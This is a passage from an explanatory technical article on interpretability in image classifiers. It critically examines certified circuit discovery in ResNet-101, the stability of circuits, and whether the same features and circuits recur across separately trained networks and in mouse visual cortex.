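where τ is the cut-off for a decision, p is the probability of deleting an image, and the brackets mean rounding down. At the default settings this is log(0.55) / log(0.6), or about 1.17, so r = 1. The guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one photograph out of 50.

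The formula comes from counting the runs that a replaced photograph can affect. If someone replaces one photograph, the random deletion removes it 60% of the time, and the search then runs on the same images it would have had without the replacement. The replacement can affect only the other 40% of runs. A channel that the search selected in just over 95% of runs must still appear in more than 55%, even if none of the affected runs select it. If someone replaces two photographs, the deletion removes both only 36% of the time, so the channel's share could fall to about 31%, which is less than a majority.

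A 55% share is still a majority, but it is well below the 95% cut-off. Anani and colleagues say that the certified circuit remains unchanged, but they prove only that the majority vote on each certified channel stays the same. A new search with one different photograph could abstain on some of those channels and return a smaller circuit.

Larger radii require more deletion. By the formula, covering 11 changes requires a deletion probability of about 0.95, and covering 59 requires about 0.99. With only 50 photographs, a probability of 0.95 leaves two or three per run, and 0.99 often leaves none. In a test where the search initially kept 60% of the channels, Anani and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply beyond a radius of about 3, while the abstention rate rose to 50–75%. With 500 photographs, accuracy was stable up to a radius of 11 and the abstention rate stayed below 30%.

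With 1,000 photographs per class, circuits certified against 59 changes were more accurate than ordinary ones on all five sets of test images. A guarantee against 59 changes is much stronger than a guarantee against one, but it still covers changes to only 6% of the photographs, compared with 2% at the default settings. It rules out circuits that depend on a few odd photographs, but not those that depend on something common to most of them, such as water behind the dragonflies.

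### Results on ResNet-101

Anani and colleagues extracted circuits for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, then set the candidate channels outside each circuit to zero and measured how often the network still predicted the right class. The table gives the results when the search ranked channels by a contribution score, with the percentage of channels kept in brackets.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
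|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-C, blurred photographs | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the ImageNet classes | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

The certified circuits are smaller than ordinary ones and score higher on every set. Averaging over many runs explains only part of the gain. Anani and colleagues also built circuits from every channel that more than half of the runs selected. These did better than ordinary circuits but clearly worse than certified ones.

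However, the large gains depend on the contribution score. Certification raised ImageNet accuracy only from 80% to 82% when the search ranked channels by average activation, and from 81% to 82% when it used the channels' ranks on individual images. In a vision transformer, included for comparison, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

Two choices also make the figures look better. For each set of test images, the table reports the circuit size with the highest accuracy on those images. The ImageNet test reuses the 50 photographs per class from the search. The other collections are a better test in that respect, although the ImageNet-C images are blurred versions of ImageNet photographs.

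### What the accuracy figures measure

The table reports each circuit's accuracy only on images from its own class. For the dragonfly circuit, this is the percentage of dragonfly images that the network classifies as "dragonfly". A network that classified every image as "dragonfly" would therefore score 100%.

This matters most for ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues describe in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and deleted those that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after this step, and they eventually chose 80. ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same design, so its score of 7% is unsurprising. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% right. Taken at face value, the results would mean that a third of ResNet-101's candidate channels outperform people on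 photographs that the whole network nearly always gets wrong.

The circuits have an advantage over people and the full network because someone has to choose the dragonfly circuit before showing it a dragonfly, and that choice already contains the answer. Removing channels also removes support for competing classes. Suppose the full network gives a photograph of a dragonfly a score of 4 for "dragonfly" and 6 for "banana". If the removed channels supplied 1 point of the dragonfly score and 5 points of the banana score, the circuit gives scores of 3 and 1. The answer is now correct, although the circuit has less evidence for a dragonfly than the full network had.

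Ordinary circuits have the same advantage but reach only 60% on ImageNet-A, so certification changes something. Accuracy on dragonflies alone can't show whether it isolates the features of a dragonfly more cleanly or biases the network more strongly towards the answer "dragonfly".

ImageNet-O gives some evidence of bias. Hendrycks and colleagues built it from images of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, keeping those to which ResNet-50 confidently gave one of the 1,000 labels anyway. A Tyrannosaurus, for example, looks much like the ImageNet class triceratops. They organise the images under 200 ImageNet class names, apparently according to ResNet-50's labels, so "accuracy" here means naming an object that isn't in the picture. The full network makes the expected mistake 81% of the time and the certified circuits make it 98% of the time, which appears in the table as an improvement.

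These images were unusually likely to mislead the circuits because each already resembled the class in question to a ResNet. Collections of this kind can also contain errors. *In or Out?* reports that in some, more than half the images contain objects from ImageNet classes after all. The 98% therefore does not estimate how often a triceratops circuit would misidentify an ordinary photograph.

An appendix to the March 2026 preprint of *Certified Circuits* measures how often the network, reduced to one class's circuit, still correctly labels photographs of other classes. The full network was correct 83% of the time, ordinary circuits 67% and certified circuits 1%. In this version of the preprint, certified circuits were correct on 96% of photographs of their own class. Anani and colleagues take the 1% as evidence that each circuit is specific to its class.

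The result shows that the circuits have lost what the network needs to recognise other things. But a network that always answered "dragonfly" would score 100% on dragonflies and 0% on everything else, which is close to the reported 96% and 1%. The preprint's test can't rule out that a circuit gives the same answer to every image, because it records only whether a cat photograph is labelled "cat", not which wrong label it gets.

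No one has measured the false-alarm rate of certified circuits, which is how often a circuit gives its own label to photographs of other classes. Without that rate, the 94% on ImageNet-A is weak evidence that a circuit recognises its class in unfamiliar photographs. For each class, ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of that class and 49,950 of others. If a dragonfly circuit recognised 48 of the 50 dragonflies but also labelled 10% of the other photographs as dragonflies, it would produce 4,995 false alarms, and only about 1% of its dragonfly labels would be right. Yu and colleagues reported false alarms for their smaller CIFAR-10 networks, and Andrade and Konkle subtracted them when scoring their AlexNet circuits.

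### Finding the same channels again

Anani and colleagues also tested whether the search finds the same channels again. They repeated it on each shifted collection and compared the result with the circuit for the same class from ImageNet. Across the collections, certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap (IoU) than ordinary ones and varied less between classes. On ImageNet-O, both kinds varied widely, which is unsurprising because its images don't show the class. OOD-CV covers only six of the classes, so its median could easily change with a different selection.

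Chance doesn't explain the certified circuits' advantage, because smaller circuits would overlap less at random. Two random selections of 34% of the channels would have an IoU of about 0.2, compared with about 0.54 for two random selections of 70%.

However, leaving out borderline channels automatically raises the overlap. For example, an ordinary circuit might have 80 channels that every search finds and 20 borderline ones, ten of which are replaced by others when the images change. The old and new circuits would share 90 channels out of 110, an IoU of 0.82. Removing the borderline channels would leave the same 80 in both and raise the IoU to 1, although those 80 are no more stable than before. Removing them is still useful, because researchers then know which channels to trust. Comparing certified circuits from different classes would show how many of the stable channels are specific to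 dragonflies and how many appear in nearly every circuit.

Agreement across random seeds is even higher but less informative. Anani and colleagues ran the method with 40 seeds on 100 classes and found an average IoU of 0.973. Even for the ten least stable classes, every pair was above 0.95. At an IoU of 0.973, two circuits of 1,290 channels each, about a third of the total, would share roughly 1,272.

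In this experiment, the seed controls only which photographs each run deletes. The network, the 50 photographs and the scoring method stay the same, and each certified circuit combines 1,000 runs. The estimated selection rate for a channel near the cut-off varies by less than one percentage point between seeds, so only channels very close to 95% can be included with one seed and excluded with another. An ordinary search on all 50 photographs would give the same circuit every time because it has no random deletion. The result shows that 1,000 runs are enough to make the certified circuit repeatable.

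### A stable average can hide changing pathways

A circuit that stays the same when the image set changes has channels whose average contributions are stable, but individual images may still use different channels. Suppose that half the dragonfly photographs show the insect from above and half from the side. One channel contributes 2 on every view from above and nothing on side views, and another does the reverse, so both contribute 1 on average. If the cut-off is 0.4, the circuits found from nearly every random subset of 20 photographs will include both channels, and certification will mark them "in". Yet each photograph uses only one of the two, and about half the pairs of photographs have neither channel in common.

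Certification could therefore produce a very stable list for a class whose images follow several distinct pathways. Those pathways might still be worth knowing, but they would be separate circuits rather than one that the network reuses.

Méloux and colleagues reported that circuits found in language models changed when researchers drew new prompts from the same source and when they rephrased the prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied both kinds of instability in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*.

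Wu and colleagues reduced the first kind by improving the contribution score. They started from a common method that uses integrated gradients and multiplies the total change in an activation by its average gradient. Suppose the input moves from one prompt to another in two steps. The activation rises by 0 and then by 2, and the gradients are 3 and 1. The common score is 2 × 2 = 4, even though the activation didn't change while the gradient was 3. The new score multiplies the gradient by the change at each step and adds the results, which gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. In repeated searches on separate samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits found with the new score overlapped at least as much as those found with the old one, and often more.

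The second kind of instability came from the models. In one test, GPT-2 small, an early language model, had to choose a verb to match a singular or plural subject. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt, and these circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's wording. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. Averaging over both groups would hide that the model was doing the same task in two ways.

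*Certified Circuits* also reports that in GPT-2 small, circuits certified against up to 59 changes in a set of 100 prompts did at least as well as ordinary ones. But the prompts for each task followed a common pattern, such as two named people going somewhere and one giving the other an object, so replacing one prompt with another is a much smaller change than rephrasing it.

### Large parts recur more than small ones

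How often a circuit recurs across inputs also depends on the size of its parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this recurrence in five language models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the most important 10% of the model's parts as the circuit. They then calculated how much of each circuit consisted of parts found in at least half of the circuits, a measure they call reuse.

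Median reuse was 88.6% in an analysis of large components and 3.9% in a separate analysis of single neurons. A second scoring method gave 78.4% and 4.5%. The large components were attention heads, which move information between words, and whole blocks of neurons. The models have 234 to 1,188 large components and 229,376 to 350,208 single neurons.

At those rates, a circuit of 23 large components would have about 20 from the common list, while a circuit of 22,900 neurons would have about 900. The neuron figure is still well above chance, because if every prompt selected a random 10% of neurons, almost none would appear in half the circuits. Ablating the recurring neurons also hurt performance on most of the tasks more than ablating a random set of the same size.

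But the large components recurred partly because the models used them across tasks. With the first scoring method, ablating a task's own circuit of large components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For neurons, the difference was far larger. Li and Subramani conclude that the large components are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task, and that neurons are too fine to describe how the model does the task in general. Their preliminary tests with learned features, similar to those from sparse autoencoders, did not solve this problem.

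Even the large-component circuits depended on the scoring method. These circuits had an average IoU of only 0.23 when the two methods were applied to the same task, compared with 0.56 when one method was applied to different tasks.

A channel in a convolutional network falls between a neuron and a large component in a language model. Like a neuron, it applies the same weights at every position, and this similarity suggests low reuse. But channels are far fewer than neurons. ResNet-101 has 3,840 at the four outputs that Anani and colleagues studied, which is closer to the number of large components in a language model. For a standard 224-by-224 image, these channels contain about 1.5 million values, one for each channel at each position. A dragonfly on the left of a photograph and one on the right can activate the same channels but different values, so a pathway made of channels will recur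 more often than one made of values at individual positions.

At the coarsest level of detail, recurrence is almost guaranteed, because every block of a ResNet runs for every image. At the level of single connections, it probably depends on depth. The Harvard group's AlexNet circuits for different classes shared far more of their connections in the first layer than in the sixth. The group didn't compare images within a class here, but the result suggests that no single level of detail will suit every layer.

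Li and Subramani's measure would work on a convolutional network with little change. Researchers could find a pathway for each of 1,000 dragonfly photographs, list the channels that appear in at least half of the pathways, and calculate how much of each pathway the list covers in each layer. Wang and colleagues found separate groups of tench photographs, which suggests that the list would miss part of many pathways. Researchers could then ablate the listed channels and test the network on other classes to see whether the channels recur because they help to recognise dragonflies or because the network needs them for almost every image.

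## Whether the same circuits form in different networks

Finding the same circuit repeatedly in one network shows that it is stable there, but the circuit could still be an accident of how that network was trained. A harder test is to train a second network from different random weights and look for the circuit again. If it reappears, it probably comes from something both networks share, such as the training photographs, the task or the architecture.

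A biased search method can also make different networks appear to share circuits. If the search favours edge-like patterns, it will find edge detectors in every network. Running the same search on untrained networks helps to rule this out.

Universality is the claim that separately trained networks contain the same features and build them with the same weighted connections. Suppose two networks each have a channel that detects dogs' heads facing left or right. One might build it from mirrored sets of detectors for the two directions, as InceptionV1 does, while the other adds up evidence of eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement. The two channels would respond almost identically to ordinary photographs, so comparing their activations would reveal the shared feature but not the difference in their circuits.

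Olah and colleagues therefore set a high standard for proof. Researchers would first have to show that many models contain the same features and not just correlated ones. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, could be highly correlated without being the same. Researchers would then have to trace the features through several layers and find the same weight structure in each model.

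### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four AlexNet-type networks on ImageNet, starting from different random weights. The networks' top-1 accuracies were almost equal, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers ran the ImageNet validation images through the networks and correlated each channel in one network with every channel in the same layer of another.

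The table shows how many channels in the first network had no match in the second network with a correlation above 0.5. The last column follows from those figures, because every channel in these networks connects to every channel in the previous layer.

| Convolutional layer | Channels without a match | Incoming connections with a match at both ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | – |
| 2 | 37% | 52% |
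| 3 | 63% | 23% |
| 4 | 92% | 3% |
| 5 | 75% | 2% |

Most early channels had a counterpart, but few later ones did. A researcher could match only about 3% of the individual connections between the third and fourth layers. The cut-off, a correlation of 0.5, is also lenient, because at that level one channel accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other.

Li and colleagues may have underestimated how much the networks have in common. They compared only channels in the same layer, so they would have missed a feature that formed one layer later in the second network. The networks might also use different numbers of channels for the same thing. If one uses six for faces and the other five, a one-to-one pairing matches the sixth face channel with an unrelated one.

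The most important reply is that networks may share features but mix them differently. A channel that mixes k uncorrelated features of equal strength has a correlation of 1/√k with each of them, which is 0.5 for four features and 0.45 for five. Two layers could therefore contain the same information without any closely matched channels.

Li and colleagues predicted each channel in one network from a weighted sum of channels in another, with a penalty that favored using only a few. Predictions were reasonably good with an average of 4.7 channels in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. The researchers concluded that small groups of channels represent the same information in different networks, although the individual channels differ.

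This test supports that conclusion only for the first two layers. With the heaviest penalty, the prediction error was about 0.5 in every layer. The lowest error at any penalty was 0.16 in the first layer and 0.34 in the second, but 0.38 to 0.44 in the other three. Li and colleagues did not fully understand why predictions were so poor in the later layers. Those layers may have differed between networks, or matching them may have required something more complicated than a weighted sum.

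### Detectors in several architectures

Olah and colleagues looked in other networks for features they already understood. They report curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50. The high-low frequency detectors, which had puzzled them at first, respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. They also found a couple of these low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, so the features don't depend entirely on ImageNet.

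*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article in the Distill series, examines the second family more closely. InceptionV1 has fifteen of these channels in layer 3a. The article identifies counterparts in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Each counterpart is a single channel, and together they cover every orientation.

Finding such an unexpected feature in different networks is more informative than finding edge detectors, which many people would have predicted. The detectors also appear at similar depths and in complete sets of orientations, which makes a chance resemblance less likely. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the article gives no numerical measure of how similar the detectors are. For the AlexNet trained on scenes, the researchers claim only to have found candidates. Curves and changes in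 frequency are also low-level features, and Olah and colleagues wrote that they might be exceptions rather than the rule.

### Whether the same weights build them

The high-low frequency article also compares weights, which is the more direct test of whether circuits recur. In InceptionV1, the strongest inputs to these detectors come from two groups of earlier channels, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. To check the grouping, the researchers approximated the weight from each earlier channel c at each position s as

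W(c, s) ≈ h(c) × H(s) + l(c) × L(s).

Here h(c) and l(c) are the channel's non-negative memberships in the high-frequency and low-frequency groups. H(s) and L(s) are maps of where each group excites or inhibits the detector. The two maps turned out to be nearly opposite.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose H is 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and L is the reverse. An image with fine detail on the left and a smooth area on the right activates the first group on the left and the second on the right, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. The mirror image gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Fine detail on both sides gives 1 − 1 = 0.

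A network could have built the detector differently, by combining earlier channels that already respond to a contrast in texture at a particular angle. InceptionV1 has at least one such channel, but its weights suggest that it acts as another detector of fine texture. The article repeats the analysis on AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 and again finds a high-frequency group and a low-frequency group with nearly opposite maps. Because another design was possible, this is evidence that the networks share a circuit as well as a feature.

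There is still much less evidence for shared circuits than for shared features. The formula always produces two groups, so the result depends on what those groups respond to. The researchers tested this in InceptionV1 with synthetic patterns of different frequencies, but relied on feature visualisations for the other networks. They don't say what share of the weights the two groups account for. The comparison across architectures covers only one step in building one kind of detector, whereas Olah and colleagues' standard requires several layers. A comparable test of the dog-head circuit would have to match four layers.

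InceptionV1's architecture raises a further doubt, because it compresses the earlier channels into a smaller number before the 3-by-3 filters combine them. The researchers acknowledge that this step resembles the formula and may explain why the two groups are so clear in that network. But it can't explain the whole result, because they found similar groups in networks without that step.

### Searching for matches in eight models

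In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues looked for shared units without deciding in advance what they should detect. Their eight models included three ResNet-50s, trained with class labels, with captions and without labels. Two others were vision transformers, and three were generators, which create images. The search had four main steps:

1. Create 1,600 images with a generator and run the other models on them.
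2. Resize the activation maps to match, then correlate units across all images and positions, whichever layers they come from.
3. Keep a pair if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.
4. Keep a generator unit only if it has a match in every other model in the comparison.

The researchers grouped similar units, which typically left about 50 shared concepts. For the tench class, these concepts included the fish and the angler's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours and skin tone. The angler had also appeared in Wang and colleagues' clusters and in Summit's graph.

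Fifty concepts is a small number compared with the 3,840 channels at the outputs of ResNet-50's four main stages, although one concept can include several channels. The number is low partly because the rule requires a match in every model. If a generator unit had an independent 50% chance of matching each of five models, it would have only a 3% chance of matching all five. We therefore can't use the count to work out what proportion of features two particular networks share.

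The matches can also be weaker than they appear, because the search compares each model with the generator, not with the other models. If two channels each have a correlation of 0.6 with the same generator unit, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.28. Dravid and colleagues also warn of spurious correlations. In one image of a dog, two matched units responded where a tongue would normally be, although no tongue was visible.

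*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on transformers, tested whether the matching method creates the agreement. It found very few matches between untrained models, and the number did not increase with model size. In trained models, the number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 15 times as many neurons would have about five times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction would fall by about two-thirds.

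The researchers propose that the most useful features get their own neurons, while each model mixes the rest in its own way. They also found that shared neurons were more selective than the others, as we would expect if this were true. If the same is true of convolutional networks, many of Li and colleagues' unmatched channels could contain features that other networks also have, but mixed differently. The channels easiest to find in several networks would also be unusually easy to interpret, and so a poor guide to the rest.

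### Dictionaries shared between models

If networks mix the same features differently, researchers need to separate the features before comparing them. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one set of 6,144 features on three vision transformers: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on ImageNet. At each training step, they translated one model's activations into the shared features and used those to reconstruct the activations of all three. Each feature had a separate direction in each model.

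More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models. Features can be active equally often but on different image patches, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often the models activated a feature on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important features, 50% to 80% of activations coincided across all three models. Across all features, the figures were 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

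The training procedure rewards features that work for all the models, so some agreement is unavoidable. As a check, the researchers compared the shared features with ones learned separately for each model. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.5. Of the shared features, 38% matched one learned for the ViT alone, 26% matched one for DINOv2 and 23% matched one for SigLIP, compared with none for random directions.

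Some of the missing matches may reflect the instability between training runs that Fel and colleagues found in ordinary autoencoders, so those low percentages don't necessarily mean that the models differ.

Some features were active only in DINOv2, including ones for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these to its training, which rewards consistency across different views of an image. So even if networks share many features, a catalogue based on one model could miss features that another model learns from its training.

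Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, went further by using the same directions for all the models and adding a private dictionary for each one. On the same three types of transformer, the shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variation in activations, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. This small gain may not mean that the models have little of their own, because training rewarded the shared dictionary for reconstructing as much as possible by itself and the models for activating its features in similar ways.

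Zhu and Luo then applied the shared dictionary to CLIP, which they had left out of the training, and it explained about half the variation. This is better evidence because the dictionary could not adapt to CLIP. But they trained a new layer to translate CLIP's activations into the dictionary's inputs, and that layer may account for some of the success.

Zhu and Luo included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, in some versions of their experiments, but their main results and those of Thasarathan and colleagues come from transformers. Both studies analyse the final layer, so they provide no evidence about whether the same connections build its features from earlier features.

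### A possible counterpart in mice

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if biologists found a feature in animals that researchers had predicted from artificial networks. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Curve detectors were less suitable because researchers already believed that animals had them.

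*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), by Ding, Tran and colleagues, describes cells whose receptive fields have two parts. One part responds to a fine texture even when it shifts, and the other responds to a fixed coarse pattern. The researchers recorded large numbers of cells and built models to predict their responses. They then used the models to create varied images that should excite a chosen cell, and tested the predictions in living mice.

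Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, says in a University of Göttingen press release that classic cells in this area respond to edges defined by brightness. The newly found cells respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, which he says are the kinds of signals needed to separate an object from its background. The detectors in InceptionV1 have a similar role.

The resemblance is strong but not exact. In InceptionV1, the low-frequency group responds to coarse patterns at almost any angle, while the coarse side of the mouse cells' receptive fields responds best to a fixed pattern. Showing the same images to both and comparing their responses would measure the match better.

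Mice don't learn from ImageNet labels, so the similarity is unlikely to come from the quirks of one dataset or training method. More plausibly, it arises because changes in texture help to find objects in natural scenes. The similarity is evidence for a shared feature, but it doesn't establish that mouse cells combine fine and coarse inputs with opposite signs, as the artificial networks do.
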